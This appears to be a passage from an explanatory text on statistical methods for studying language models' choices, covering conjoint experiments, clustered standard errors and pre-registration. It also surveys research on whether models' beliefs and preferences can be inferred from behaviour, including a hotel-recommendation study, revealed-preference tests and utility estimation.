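Conjoint designs get round this by drawing every attribute of every option at random in each trial. Any particular list may never come up, but about half the kettles will carry a badge, and those will have much the same prices, positions and competitors as the rest, so it is fair to compare the two groups. Marketing researchers have used conjoint analysis since the early 1970s, but the usual advice was to show people a small, systematically chosen set of options. Hainmueller and colleagues proposed drawing the attributes at random instead. In one of their experiments, 311 Americans each chose between six pairs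 of imaginary presidential candidates with eight random attributes. The participants saw fewer than 4,000 of the 186,624 possible candidates. Researchers have since run randomised choice experiments on AI agents that shop online, as in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025).

Some random combinations make no sense, so in a second experiment, about immigrants, Hainmueller and colleagues ruled out doctors who had never been to college. But an experiment with such a rule produces no data about the excluded cases.

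The paired edit is easier to interpret and usually cheaper to run when the question is about one factor. A conjoint design is better for finding out how much each of several factors matters, because it measures them all on the same scale in the same trials.

### The average marginal component effect

The usual summary of a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller and colleagues introduced. It is the average change in the probability that an option is chosen when one of its attributes changes and the others vary at random.

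For the badge, let *a* stand for everything else that the design randomises, including the kettle's price and position, the details of the competing kettles, and the wording of the request if that varies too. Let π(*a*) be the probability that the design produces the combination *a*. Then

AMCE = Σₐ π(*a*) × [P(chosen | badge, *a*) − P(chosen | no badge, *a*)].

The experimenter finds how much the badge changes the kettle's chance of selection for each combination, then averages the results, giving more weight to combinations that the design produces more often.

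The average marginal component effect (AMCE) of a badge on a kettle is how much the badge changes the model's probability of choosing that kettle, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes. Nobody could compare every combination directly, since most never come up, but random assignment makes this unnecessary. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) explains that when the design assigns each attribute independently, the AMCE equals the share of badged kettles that the model chose minus the share of unbadged kettles that it chose. This holds even if the badge's effect depends on the price.

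The method assumes that earlier choices don't affect later ones. People might judge the fifth pair of candidates against the first four, but a researcher can give a model each choice in a new conversation. Hainmueller and colleagues also assume that the order of the options doesn't affect the choice. This is often false for language models, so the researcher has to shuffle the options and accept an effect averaged over positions.

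The formula gives a valid average however the model decides, whether it weighs every attribute or just takes the cheapest kettle with a badge. This is convenient for studying a black box, but it means an AMCE can't show which of those two things the model does. Economists often go further and fit a utility function to the choices. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews several studies that do this.

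### An invented example

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model to choose between two similar kettles at the same price, which is $20 in half of the trials and $80 in the other half. One kettle, the target, carries a "recommended" badge in 400 trials and no badge in another 400. The model picks the target 50% of the time without the badge and 62% of the time with it, so the badge's average marginal component effect (AMCE) is 12 percentage points.

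If all the trials are independent, the standard error of that difference is

√(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 400 + 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 5 to 19 points. The badge seems to work, though the researcher can't be precise about how well.

Next she splits the results by price.

| Price of both kettles | Chosen without badge | Chosen with badge | Effect of badge |
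|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 50% | 74% | +24 points |
| $80 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Both prices together | 50% | 62% | +12 points |

The badge's effect depends on the price, which statisticians call an interaction. The 12-point average doesn't show this, and it isn't the badge's effect at either price.

The average is still useful. *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* defends the AMCE in political science, arguing that it measures how an attribute changes a candidate's expected share of the vote, however voters combine the attributes. Similarly, a seller with equal numbers of cheap and expensive kettles could expect badges to add 12 points overall. But the figure depends on the mix of prices as well as on the model. The same model would have produced an AMCE of 21.6 points if nine in ten kettles had cost $20, and 2.4 points if one in ten had. Hainmueller and colleagues suggest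 that researchers could weight the combinations to match the real world, which here means using the shop's actual mix of prices.

A model can also match people's choices on average but choose in a different way. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) reports on models that stood in for people in conjoint experiments. The models came fairly close to people's choices on each attribute separately, but they reproduced the combinations people chose much less consistently.

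Interactions are harder to measure than average effects. Each price has only 200 trials with the badge and 200 without, so the standard errors of the badge's effects at the two prices are about 4.7 and 5 points, and the standard error of the difference between those effects is 6.9. This is twice the standard error of the average effect, and halving it would take four times as many trials. An interaction of 24 points is still large enough to detect, but one of 8 points would probably not be. When attributes have several levels, the apparent size of an interaction can also depend on which level the researcher uses as the baseline. *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments* proposes a measure that does not depend on this choice.

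The table's estimate of zero for $80 kettles is also uncertain. With a standard error of 5 points, the badge's true effect could be anywhere from about −10 to +10. A result may fail to reach statistical significance because the experiment was small, so the researcher needs an equivalence test to claim that the badge makes no practical difference. She decides in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, say 1.5 points, and then tests whether the data rule out effects both above +1.5 and below −1.5. In this example, that would take at least 6,000 trials in each condition.

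### Why more draws may not help

The 3.5-point standard error assumed 800 independent trials. But if every trial used the request "Which of these kettles should I buy?", we could send it another thousand times and measure the badge's effect more precisely for that sentence, but we would learn almost nothing about its effect when a shopper writes "Help me pick a kettle."

How much this matters depends on how much the badge's effect varies between phrasings. Suppose the standard deviation is 15 points (also an invented figure). The standard error of the estimated effect for phrasings in general then depends mostly on how many phrasings the researcher used.

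| Phrasings | Trials per phrasing, with and without badge | Standard error if all trials count as independent | Standard error for phrasings in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 + 400 | 3.5 points | 15.4 points |
| 1 | 4,000 + 4,000 | 1.1 points | 15.0 points |
| 10 | 40 + 40 | 3.5 points | 5.9 points |
| 40 | 10 + 10 | 3.5 points | 4.2 points |

Drawing ten times as many samples from one phrasing barely reduces the uncertainty about other phrasings, although it makes the usual calculation look far more precise. With only one phrasing, the researcher also can't estimate how much the effect varies across phrasings. Psychologists call a version of this mistake the fixed-effect fallacy, and *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) argues that most studies of prompting have the same flaw.

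Clustered standard errors allow for the dependence between trials. Let *s*ᵢ꜀ be the result of trial *i* with phrasing *c*, *s̄* the overall average, *n* the number of trials, and SE the ordinary standard error. The formula in Miller's paper is

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ꜀ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*s*ᵢ꜀ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ꜀ − *s̄*).

The extra term takes every pair of trials that share a phrasing, multiplies their deviations from the average, and adds up the products. If trials with the same phrasing tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows, whereas the products of unrelated trials roughly cancel. In a reading test where many questions concern the same passage, Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. For the badge, a simpler method is to calculate its effect separately for each phrasing and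 base the standard error on the spread of those effects.

A simple formula estimates how much correlation between draws increases the variance of a plain average, such as the share of trials in which the model picks the target. With *n* draws per phrasing and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance is 1 + ρ(*n* − 1) times as large as it would be with independent draws. With 40 draws per phrasing and a correlation of 0.1, it is 4.9 times as large, so 400 draws give about as much precision as 80 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026) gives this formula and cites a rule of thumb that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters, because with fewer they tend to be too small.

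The choice of cluster depends on what the researcher wants to generalise about. Blumer and colleagues compared 200 pairs of names in two orders with 50 phrasings, for 20,000 comparisons per model, but treated their sample size as 200 because their conclusions were about names. They also found that small changes in wording could strengthen or weaken a preference, often for no obvious reason. Even 50 phrasings may cover only a narrow range of wordings, since theirs were all paraphrases of the question "Which of these two names do you prefer?"

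Wording doesn't always matter this much. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four versions of the prompt on a large multiple-choice exam, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Wording may have less effect on questions with a right answer than on a choice between two baby names. In a safety test where other models judged the responses, the wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the overall score. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8%, and disagreements between judges over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Researchers who use a model to sort free-text answers should therefore try several models.

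Messing recommends a small pilot study to find where the variation comes from before spending the budget. In the safety test, moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. In two of his applications, ignoring such sources of variation made the standard errors 53% to 70% too small.

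Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of noise. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise answer with a particular word 51% of the time gives that answer every time. A badge that raised a kettle's chance of being chosen from 49% to 51% would then appear to raise it from 0% to 100%. Temperature zero is appropriate only if researchers want to study that setting.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

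Another hundred trials cost very little, so a researcher whose result is nearly significant can easily run them and test again. Molitor and colleagues simulated this repeated testing in an experiment where no attribute had any effect. They tested one attribute after every ten participants, from the 100th to the 2,500th. An ordinary test with a nominal 5% error rate gave a false positive at some point in about 35% of the simulations. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the number of trials beforehand. They can also use the method Molitor and colleagues propose, which kept the error rate below 5% by using wider intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks.

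The researcher can also bias the result, deliberately or without noticing, by choosing the wording, model or rule for sorting answers after seeing what each one produces. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues, who found that in studies that use language models to label text, an analyst who chose the model and prompt in bad faith could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

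The researcher should therefore write down in advance the main comparison and the direction she expects, the number of trials or the rule for stopping, the unit for the standard errors, and the interactions she will test. Eight attributes have 28 possible pairs, and on average one or two would appear to interact by chance at the 5% level. If she tests many effects, she should also correct for the number of tests. *evalci* (2026) describes a software package that makes this correction for model evaluations. On one public leaderboard, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant after the correction.

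### Twelve models choose a hotel

*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) uses a conjoint design to find out which features of a hotel lead language models to recommend it. The paper is a preprint from June. Many of the twelve models it tests are old, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several small open-weight models, but four are more recent Claude models. Two of the three researchers work for a travel company, which also paid for the computing. The researchers promise a public archive of the data, but the paper's data statement offers the data only on request.

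In each trial, a model received a traveller's request and five invented hotels, and had to recommend one. The traveller was on business, with a family on a tight budget, or in a couple who cared about sustainability. The researchers wrote nine phrasings of the request, randomised seven attributes of each hotel and shuffled the list. Every hotel had four stars and was near the city centre. The researchers planned to give each model the same 3,024 choices in the main experiment, and to test other temperatures and formats in smaller runs.

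A model that picked at random would recommend each hotel 20% of the time. The table gives the average effects across all twelve models.

| Change to the hotel | Effect on its chance of being the one recommended, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Guest rating of 4.7 instead of 3.9 | +31.6 | 30.9 to 32.4 |
| Guest rating of 4.3 instead of 3.9 | +10.1 | 9.4 to 10.7 |
| $249 a night instead of $129 | −30.0 | −30.8 to −29.3 |
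| $189 a night instead of $129 | −21.4 | −22.2 to −20.5 |
| Eco-certification | +11.6 | 11.0 to 12.2 |
| 2,100 reviews instead of 45 | +8.3 | 7.6 to 9.1 |
| Latest review 3 days old instead of 11 months | +1.6 | 0.9 to 2.2 |
| Part of a chain instead of independent | −1.8 | −2.4 to −1.2 |
| Management responds to reviews | +0.1 | −0.5 to +0.7 |
| Fifth on the list instead of first | −3.7 | −4.7 to −2.7 |

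Rating and price mattered most, and all twelve models favoured higher ratings and lower prices. Management responses had almost no effect on average. Before collecting the data, Baig and colleagues set 1.5 points as the smallest effect that would matter, and an equivalence test ruled out anything larger in either direction. The test covers only the average of the twelve models, so one of them could still respond more strongly.

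The researchers had also recorded twelve hypotheses in advance. They report that the data support ten, but that count is too high, because one of the ten predicted that belonging to a chain would help a hotel and the measured effect was negative. The test they used detects an effect in either direction, so it gave a significant result even though the prediction had failed.

The researchers clustered their standard errors by choice set, the list of five hotels. This accounts for one hotel's gain being another's loss, and for all the models seeing the same lists. It doesn't account for phrasing, but each effect varied little across the nine versions of the request, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points or less. By a rough calculation, clustering by phrasing instead would widen the interval for the top rating from 0.7 to about 1.1 points on either side. The smallest effects, such as that of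 a recent review, are less certain. Sending every list repeatedly would have added almost nothing. When the researchers sent 108 of the lists five times each, eight of the eleven retested models made the same choice every time.

One check failed because a joint test of the 40 hotel names was highly significant, although the names were neutral surnames, such as Arden or Calloway, that should have had no effect. Baig and colleagues attribute this to the large sample and say each name had a small influence. An ordinary test of this kind also treats repeated presentations of the same list as independent, which would exaggerate the evidence. Since the names were random, they shouldn't have distorted the other estimates, but the result suggests that seemingly neutral text can still affect a model's choices.

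The average effect of list position is misleading. Across the twelve models, the first hotel had a pooled advantage of 2.9 points, but about 2.2 of those points came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. Most of the models barely responded to list position, and the other eleven must have averaged less than one point.

The models also had to give a reason of one or two sentences after each choice. The researchers counted how often the reasons mentioned each attribute and compared this with the attribute's measured effect. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85 depending on the model (1 would be perfect agreement). But no more than 0.7% of the reasons mentioned list position, and few mentioned the number of reviews, which had a larger effect. One model mentioned the hotel's brand in 55% of its reasons, although brand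 had very little effect on the choices overall. These counts are an imperfect measure of how much weight a model claims to give an attribute, since a short recommendation will naturally list the chosen hotel's good points. The failure to mention position is harder to justify, at least for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The eco-certification result shows how much an AMCE depends on what the researchers average over. In Baig and colleagues' experiment, a third of the travellers cared about sustainability, so the 11.6-point effect would probably have been smaller with a more ordinary mix. The effect also ranged from 0.2 points in one model to 29.9 in another. Baig and colleagues conclude that the models give certification more weight than people do, but they base this on comparing the average with published studies of travellers who saw different hotels.

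They also convert the effects into money. A price rise of $120 a night lowers a hotel's chance of being chosen by 30 points, or a quarter of a point per dollar, which makes certification worth about $46 a night. It is worth $65 for the couple who care about sustainability and $37 for the family. First place on the list is worth about $12. These conversions assume that each extra dollar has the same effect, but the first $60 lowered the chance by 21.4 points and the next $60 by only 8.7. At the rate for the first $60, certification would be worth about $33 a night and first place about $8.

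## Can a model's beliefs and preferences be inferred from its choices?

An experiment on loan applications can show that a low income makes a model more likely to reject an applicant. Saying that the model believes people on low incomes won't repay is a stronger claim, because it also has implications for decisions the experiment didn't cover. A model with that belief should also ask the applicant for more security, advise his friends against lending him money, and give a high figure when asked for the probability of default.

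Someone who attributes a belief or preference to a model is claiming that a single unobserved quantity, which statisticians call a latent variable, explains many different responses. Researchers can test this claim by estimating the quantity from some of the responses and using it to predict the others.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ran this test on nine models. In one of their three settings, the model reads a patient's profile from an American health survey, with details such as age, body mass index and smoking, and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. They asked each model 16 different questions about each of 500 patients.

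Three of the questions ask how likely the disease is. The model answers with a number from 0 to 1, a point on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. Another question asks only whether to screen the patient. The other twelve also tell the model how cautious to be, using three kinds of instruction. The instructions below all imply that the model should act if the probability of disease is above one third.

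| Framing | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
| Cost of errors | Missing a case is twice as costly as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | Accepting wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not |

If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected gain from the bet is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above one third. The researchers also wrote versions with thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

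They then assumed that the model has one degree of belief, *z*, for each patient, and that its yes-or-no decisions follow the rule

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*),

where *a* = 1 means that the model acts, by screening the patient or accepting the bet. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. The slope β controls how sharply the decisions change as *z* rises. Together, α and β determine the threshold, which is the value of *z* at which the model acts half the time.

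A hypothetical model with β = 4 and a threshold of one third must have an α of about 2.77, because the logit of one third is −0.69. For a patient with *z* = 0.5, logit(*z*) is zero and the right-hand side is 2.77, so the model acts with probability 0.94. For a patient with *z* = 0.2, the right-hand side is −2.77 and the probability is 0.06. If β were 1 with the same threshold, these probabilities would be 0.67 and 0.33. The model would still be more likely than not to act only for the first patient, but we could predict its choices from *z* much less reliably.

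The test is meaningful only if the rule is simple because, as Smolin and Wilder point out, a flexible enough rule could encode any behaviour in a single number. In their rule, the chance of acting can only rise as *z* rises. They also assume that the model's numerical estimates average out to *z*, which puts *z* on the probability scale. Neither a second latent variable nor a more flexible curve improved the predictions.

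They set aside a fifth of the patients for testing and fitted the rule on the rest. For each test patient, they estimated *z* from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the thirteen decisions. They then estimated *z* from the decisions and predicted the answers about likelihood.

### How well one belief predicts

The second setting was Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who has secretly been assigned to eliminate them. The model read a transcript from one player's point of view and judged whether another player was a werewolf. In the third setting, the model read a description of a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

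The latent variable *z* predicted the most capable models' answers well in all three settings. The concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions ordered correctly, was between 0.8 and 0.95 (guessing would give 0.5). The predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They were much worse for the less capable models, whose decisions followed *z* only weakly and erratically.

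In these tests, the researchers had already seen how the model answered each kind of question for other patients. A sceptic could say that they had learned sixteen separate habits. They therefore fitted the rule on two of the three framings and used it to predict the third. This requires a version that works for instructions the researchers haven't fitted:

logit Pr(*a* = 1 | *z*) = α + β [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)].

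Here τ is the threshold implied by the instruction, and α and β are the same for all framings. With α = 0 and β = 4, the rule predicts that for a patient with *z* = 0.2, the model will act with probability 0.06 when the threshold is one third, 0.50 when it is 20%, and 0.96 when it is 10%. The rule makes the same predictions for bets at the equivalent odds, even if it was fitted without data on bets.

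For the most capable models, these predictions put almost every pair of cases in the right order and accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. They remained accurate when the researchers fitted the rule on two settings and tested it on the third, even when the framing was also new. This is the paper's best evidence for something like a belief, because a rule fitted to stated thresholds should not predict bets unless the model's answers to both depend on roughly the same estimate. The predictions were considerably less accurate for less capable models.

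The less capable models also showed framing effects. For example, they often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have a single degree of belief for each case but convert it into decisions differently in each framing. This difference would explain the pattern, but allowing for it also makes the belief hypothesis easier to satisfy, because a model can ignore the stated threshold completely and still fit a rule with a separate α for each question. The tests on unseen framings don't allow this, and the less capable models did worse on them.

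For the best models, a single request for a numerical probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance, measured above chance, of all the other answers combined.

None of this shows that the beliefs are correct. A model that consistently mistook healthy patients for sick ones could still score very well, because the researchers were predicting its answers, not the patients' health. The prompts also told the model to give its reasoning before answering, so a capable model could write down a probability estimate and then compare it with the threshold. In that case, *z* may describe an estimate the model makes afresh each time rather than an opinion it already had.

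Another of Smolin and Wilder's experiments supports this possibility. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case five times, and sampled five probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Decisions were also generally easier to predict from estimates that followed the same reasoning. Two conversations with the same model about the same patient can therefore involve different beliefs, although they are usually similar enough for one conversation to help predict the other.

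### Preferences and the problem of consistency

Economists have long tried to infer people's preferences from their purchases. A ranking of options inferred in this way is called a revealed preference. Before estimating one, a researcher needs to know whether the choices are consistent with any ranking.

Suppose that a model has $10 to spend on rice and beans on each of two days, with these results.

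| Day | Price per kilo | What the model buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Rice $1, beans $2 | 2 kg of rice, 4 kg of beans | $8 |
| Tuesday | Rice $2, beans $1 | 4 kg of rice, 2 kg of beans | $8 |

On each day, the model could have bought the other day's basket and had $2 left for more food. It therefore seems to prefer Monday's basket on Monday and Tuesday's basket on Tuesday. If more food is better than less, no stable ranking is consistent with both choices.

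The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out this kind of contradiction. One basket is revealed preferred to another if the chooser picked it when the other was affordable, or if a chain of such choices connects them. If basket X is revealed preferred to basket Y, GARP requires that the chooser never pick Y when X costs less. If the model had bought 4 kg of rice and 3 kg of beans on Monday, and 3 kg of rice and 4 kg of beans on Tuesday, each basket would have cost $11 on the other day. That is more than the model could have afforded, so its choices would satisfy GARP.

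Afriat's theorem, which Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes as a basis for testing language models, connects this check to utility. It states that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function exists that the chooser could have been maximising. The function can always be continuous, increasing in every good, and concave, which means roughly that it has no increasing returns. The theorem also provides a way to check. Let *x*ₜ be the basket chosen at prices *p*ₜ. A suitable utility function exists exactly when we can find numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of choices *s* and *t*,

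*u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).

The product on the right is how much more basket *s* would have cost than basket *t* at the prices of choice *t*. In the table, Tuesday's basket costs $2 less than Monday's at Monday's prices, so its utility must be lower by at least 2λ. But by the same argument, comparing the baskets at Tuesday's prices, its utility must be higher, so no numbers satisfy both conditions. With the consistent choices, the other basket would have cost $1 more each time, so giving the baskets equal utility satisfies both inequalities.

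The theorem doesn't require any assumptions about how much the model values rice or beans, but it doesn't identify the correct utility function, and many will usually fit the same choices. Some sets of choices also can't violate GARP. For example, if prices stay the same and only the budget grows, a chooser who spends everything will always satisfy it.

On the other hand, one inconsistent choice is enough to fail the test. In an experiment analysed in *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026), 154 people each chose from 50 budgets, and only 20 people satisfied the axiom throughout. Researchers therefore often report the critical cost efficiency index. They count an alternative as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the chooser spent, and the index is the largest *e* that removes the contradictions. It is 0.8 in the rice and beans example and 1 for fully consistent choices.

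As Andrews reports, Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average on this measure in choices about risk, time, sharing and food, better than people in comparable experiments. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and the test used only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets. Even a one-line program that always spends 80% of its budget on beans would get a perfect score, because spending in fixed shares maximises a simple utility function.

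The score can also miss framing effects. Suppose a model spends 80% of its money on whichever food the prompt lists second. If every prompt lists the foods in the same order, the model spends 80% on the same food at any price and scores 1. But if the prompt lists rice first on Monday and beans first on Tuesday, the model buys the two contradictory baskets in the table. An experimenter who used only one order would not detect this.

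Andrews recommends describing each problem in several ways and counting contradictory choices across the descriptions as failures. But he would keep the model's assigned role fixed, because it isn't clear that a model should make the same choices in different roles. He cites a study by Wen in which giving a model a specialist persona, such as "biotechnology expert", substantially reduced its compliance with GARP.

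### Reading utilities from a model's scores

With an open model, a researcher can examine the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens, as well as count its choices. Buchanan and Foster (2026) start from these scores in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. If the model has to answer "A" or "B", the odds of A over B at temperature *T* are exp((*u*A − *u*B) / *T*), where *u*A and *u*B are the scores. Economists get the same formula by assuming that a person adds a certain kind of random noise to the utility of each option and picks the highest total. A model's scores can therefore be treated as utilities, with the temperature setting the amount of noise. Anyone with the weights can read these scores directly instead of estimating them, as they would have to do with a person's utilities.

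This equivalence is a fact about the formula and holds for any scores at all, including those of a model that always answers "A". The scores tell us something about preferences only if they change sensibly from one set of options to another, which Buchanan and Foster tested by having twelve models choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent, and the model had to name its choice in a single token without reasoning first. The researchers assumed that the value of a portfolio is

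*V* = μ − *b* (σ² + μ²),

where a larger *b* means a stronger aversion to risk. They estimated *b* from the scores of seven open models. For five closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, they asked for the same choices repeatedly and found the value of *b* that best explained the answers.

All twelve models were averse to risk, with *b* ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. For example, a model might choose between a portfolio that returns 8% with a standard deviation of 20% and one that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. With the estimate for Qwen 3 14B, near the bottom of the range, the portfolios are worth 6.6 and 8.9, so it favours the riskier one. With the estimate for Ministral 3 8B, at the top, they are worth about 2.9 and 0.5, so it favours the safer one. A second parameter, which measures how strongly these values affect the scores, implies that Qwen would choose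 the riskier portfolio about 81% of the time, but Ministral would choose the safer one only about 56%.

The models scored almost perfectly on some tests of consistency and very badly on others. When one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve favoured it. The table gives scores for five of the models on three other tests, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Ranks three portfolios without a cycle | Treats identical portfolios alike | Ignores a worse third option |
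|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

When both options were the same portfolio, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always chose the same label. Adding a third portfolio worse than both others should not change the odds between those two, but GPT-4o's score of 0.301 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of nearly six, enough to turn a 50–50 choice into 85–15.

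These results are compatible with the good scores in the first column because Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and removed the effect of position before checking for cycles. The models rank the options fairly consistently, but their choices also depend strongly on how the options are presented. Buchanan and Foster consider the bias between identical portfolios harmless, since the investor gets the same portfolio either way. The bias matters more when two options differ but are almost equally attractive, because their order may decide which one the model recommends.

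The study used one-token answers from models that weren't reasoning. The assumed formula explained some models' choices much better than others', and it fit Claude Sonnet 4.6 worst. The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. Such a measured preference may therefore change with further training.

### Strengthening one side of the choice

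Portfolios come with numbers, so it is easy to see when one is better than another. Mazeika and colleagues had made a much broader claim in 2025, that models' values become more coherent as the models get larger. They based this on a utility function fitted to models' choices between pairs of statements about the world, which covered many subjects.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They ask whether the preferences extend to new versions of the same outcomes. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. If it agrees that the new version is an improvement but still prefers B, its preferences form a cycle.

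Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each of 100 statements used by Mazeika and colleagues. GPT-5.5 checked that the seven versions, including the original, were in the right order. The model under test then chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. For each original statement and each unrelated one, this gives a seven-point curve showing how often the model chose each version. If the model is coherent, the curve should never fall as the versions get better.

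| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest was less coherent than Mini in both conditions. Ajayi and colleagues take this as evidence that coherence doesn't simply grow with scale.

The test is deliberately strict, since a curve fails if it drops even slightly between two neighbouring versions. Some failures may therefore reflect small fluctuations near indifference rather than real reversals. Other models also determined the order of the versions, so a tested model that disagreed about what counts as an improvement would look incoherent. Still, a utility function that represented a model's values in general should do better than this when an option becomes more attractive.

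### When the preferred outcome is a reward

A person who would much rather save 1,000 lives than 10 will usually work harder to save the 1,000. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do the same. They first asked seven models to choose between outcomes of four kinds: saving people of particular religions, saving people from particular countries, saving animals, and adopting various policies. They used these choices to fit a separate set of utilities for each model and each kind of outcome. They assumed that the more one outcome's utility exceeds another's, the more often the model will choose it.

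The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome. By this usual standard, the models had clear preferences.

The researchers then gave the models ordinary writing tasks and described each as a competition in which, for example, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's essay won. One version of the prompt used an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which outcome went with each piece.

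The pieces written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is indistinguishable from chance. There was no clear benefit in any of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks (essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese).

They ran the same comparison with other changes to the prompt, to check that the writing could improve and that the judges would notice.

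| Change to the prompt | How often its version won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no cause | 40.5% |

The appeal to do well had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. It made the reports on technical failures 66 words longer on average, whereas offering a preferred outcome added fewer than two. The models therefore had room to improve. The preferred outcomes didn't have more effect when the gap in utility was larger, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing compared with a competition where nothing was at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

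Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences don't motivate the models the way similar preferences would motivate an animal. It doesn't follow that the preferences have no effect.

Companies train models to do good work for anyone who asks, and a conscientious translator might work equally hard whichever charity gets the prize. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused, though the results for task performance were mixed. Preferences may predict advice better than translation quality because giving advice also involves favouring one outcome over another. The seven models also didn't include the strongest available.

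### Is good prediction enough?

Whether any of this amounts to belief or desire depends partly on what those words mean. Interpretationists hold that the right pattern of behaviour is enough. In Goldstein and Lederman's version, quoted by Smolin and Wilder, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, the kidney disease results are direct evidence that the best models have beliefs about the patients.

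Interpretationism is attractive partly because it matches how we would treat an unfamiliar creature. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of advanced aliens who contact humanity. We could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. Most theories of belief don't require any accompanying feeling, so we can investigate whether language models have beliefs without first settling on a theory of consciousness.

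The usual objection to interpretationism is that its standard is too easy to meet. Some versions might imply that a thermometer has beliefs, since we can predict its reading by supposing it believes the room is at a certain temperature and wants to report it. A program that always spends 80% of its money on beans would likewise have a preference for beans. *AI Wellbeing* distinguishes pure interpretationism, which accepts such conclusions, from a supplemented version, which requires the system to meet certain background conditions as well as behave predictably.

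Belief might require internal representations of the world as well as dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both and argue that language models satisfy important conditions from several theories of representation. Someone who requires both could accept every prediction that Smolin and Wilder made and still want to know what inside the model produces the predicted behaviour. Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept their results and deny that the models believe anything.

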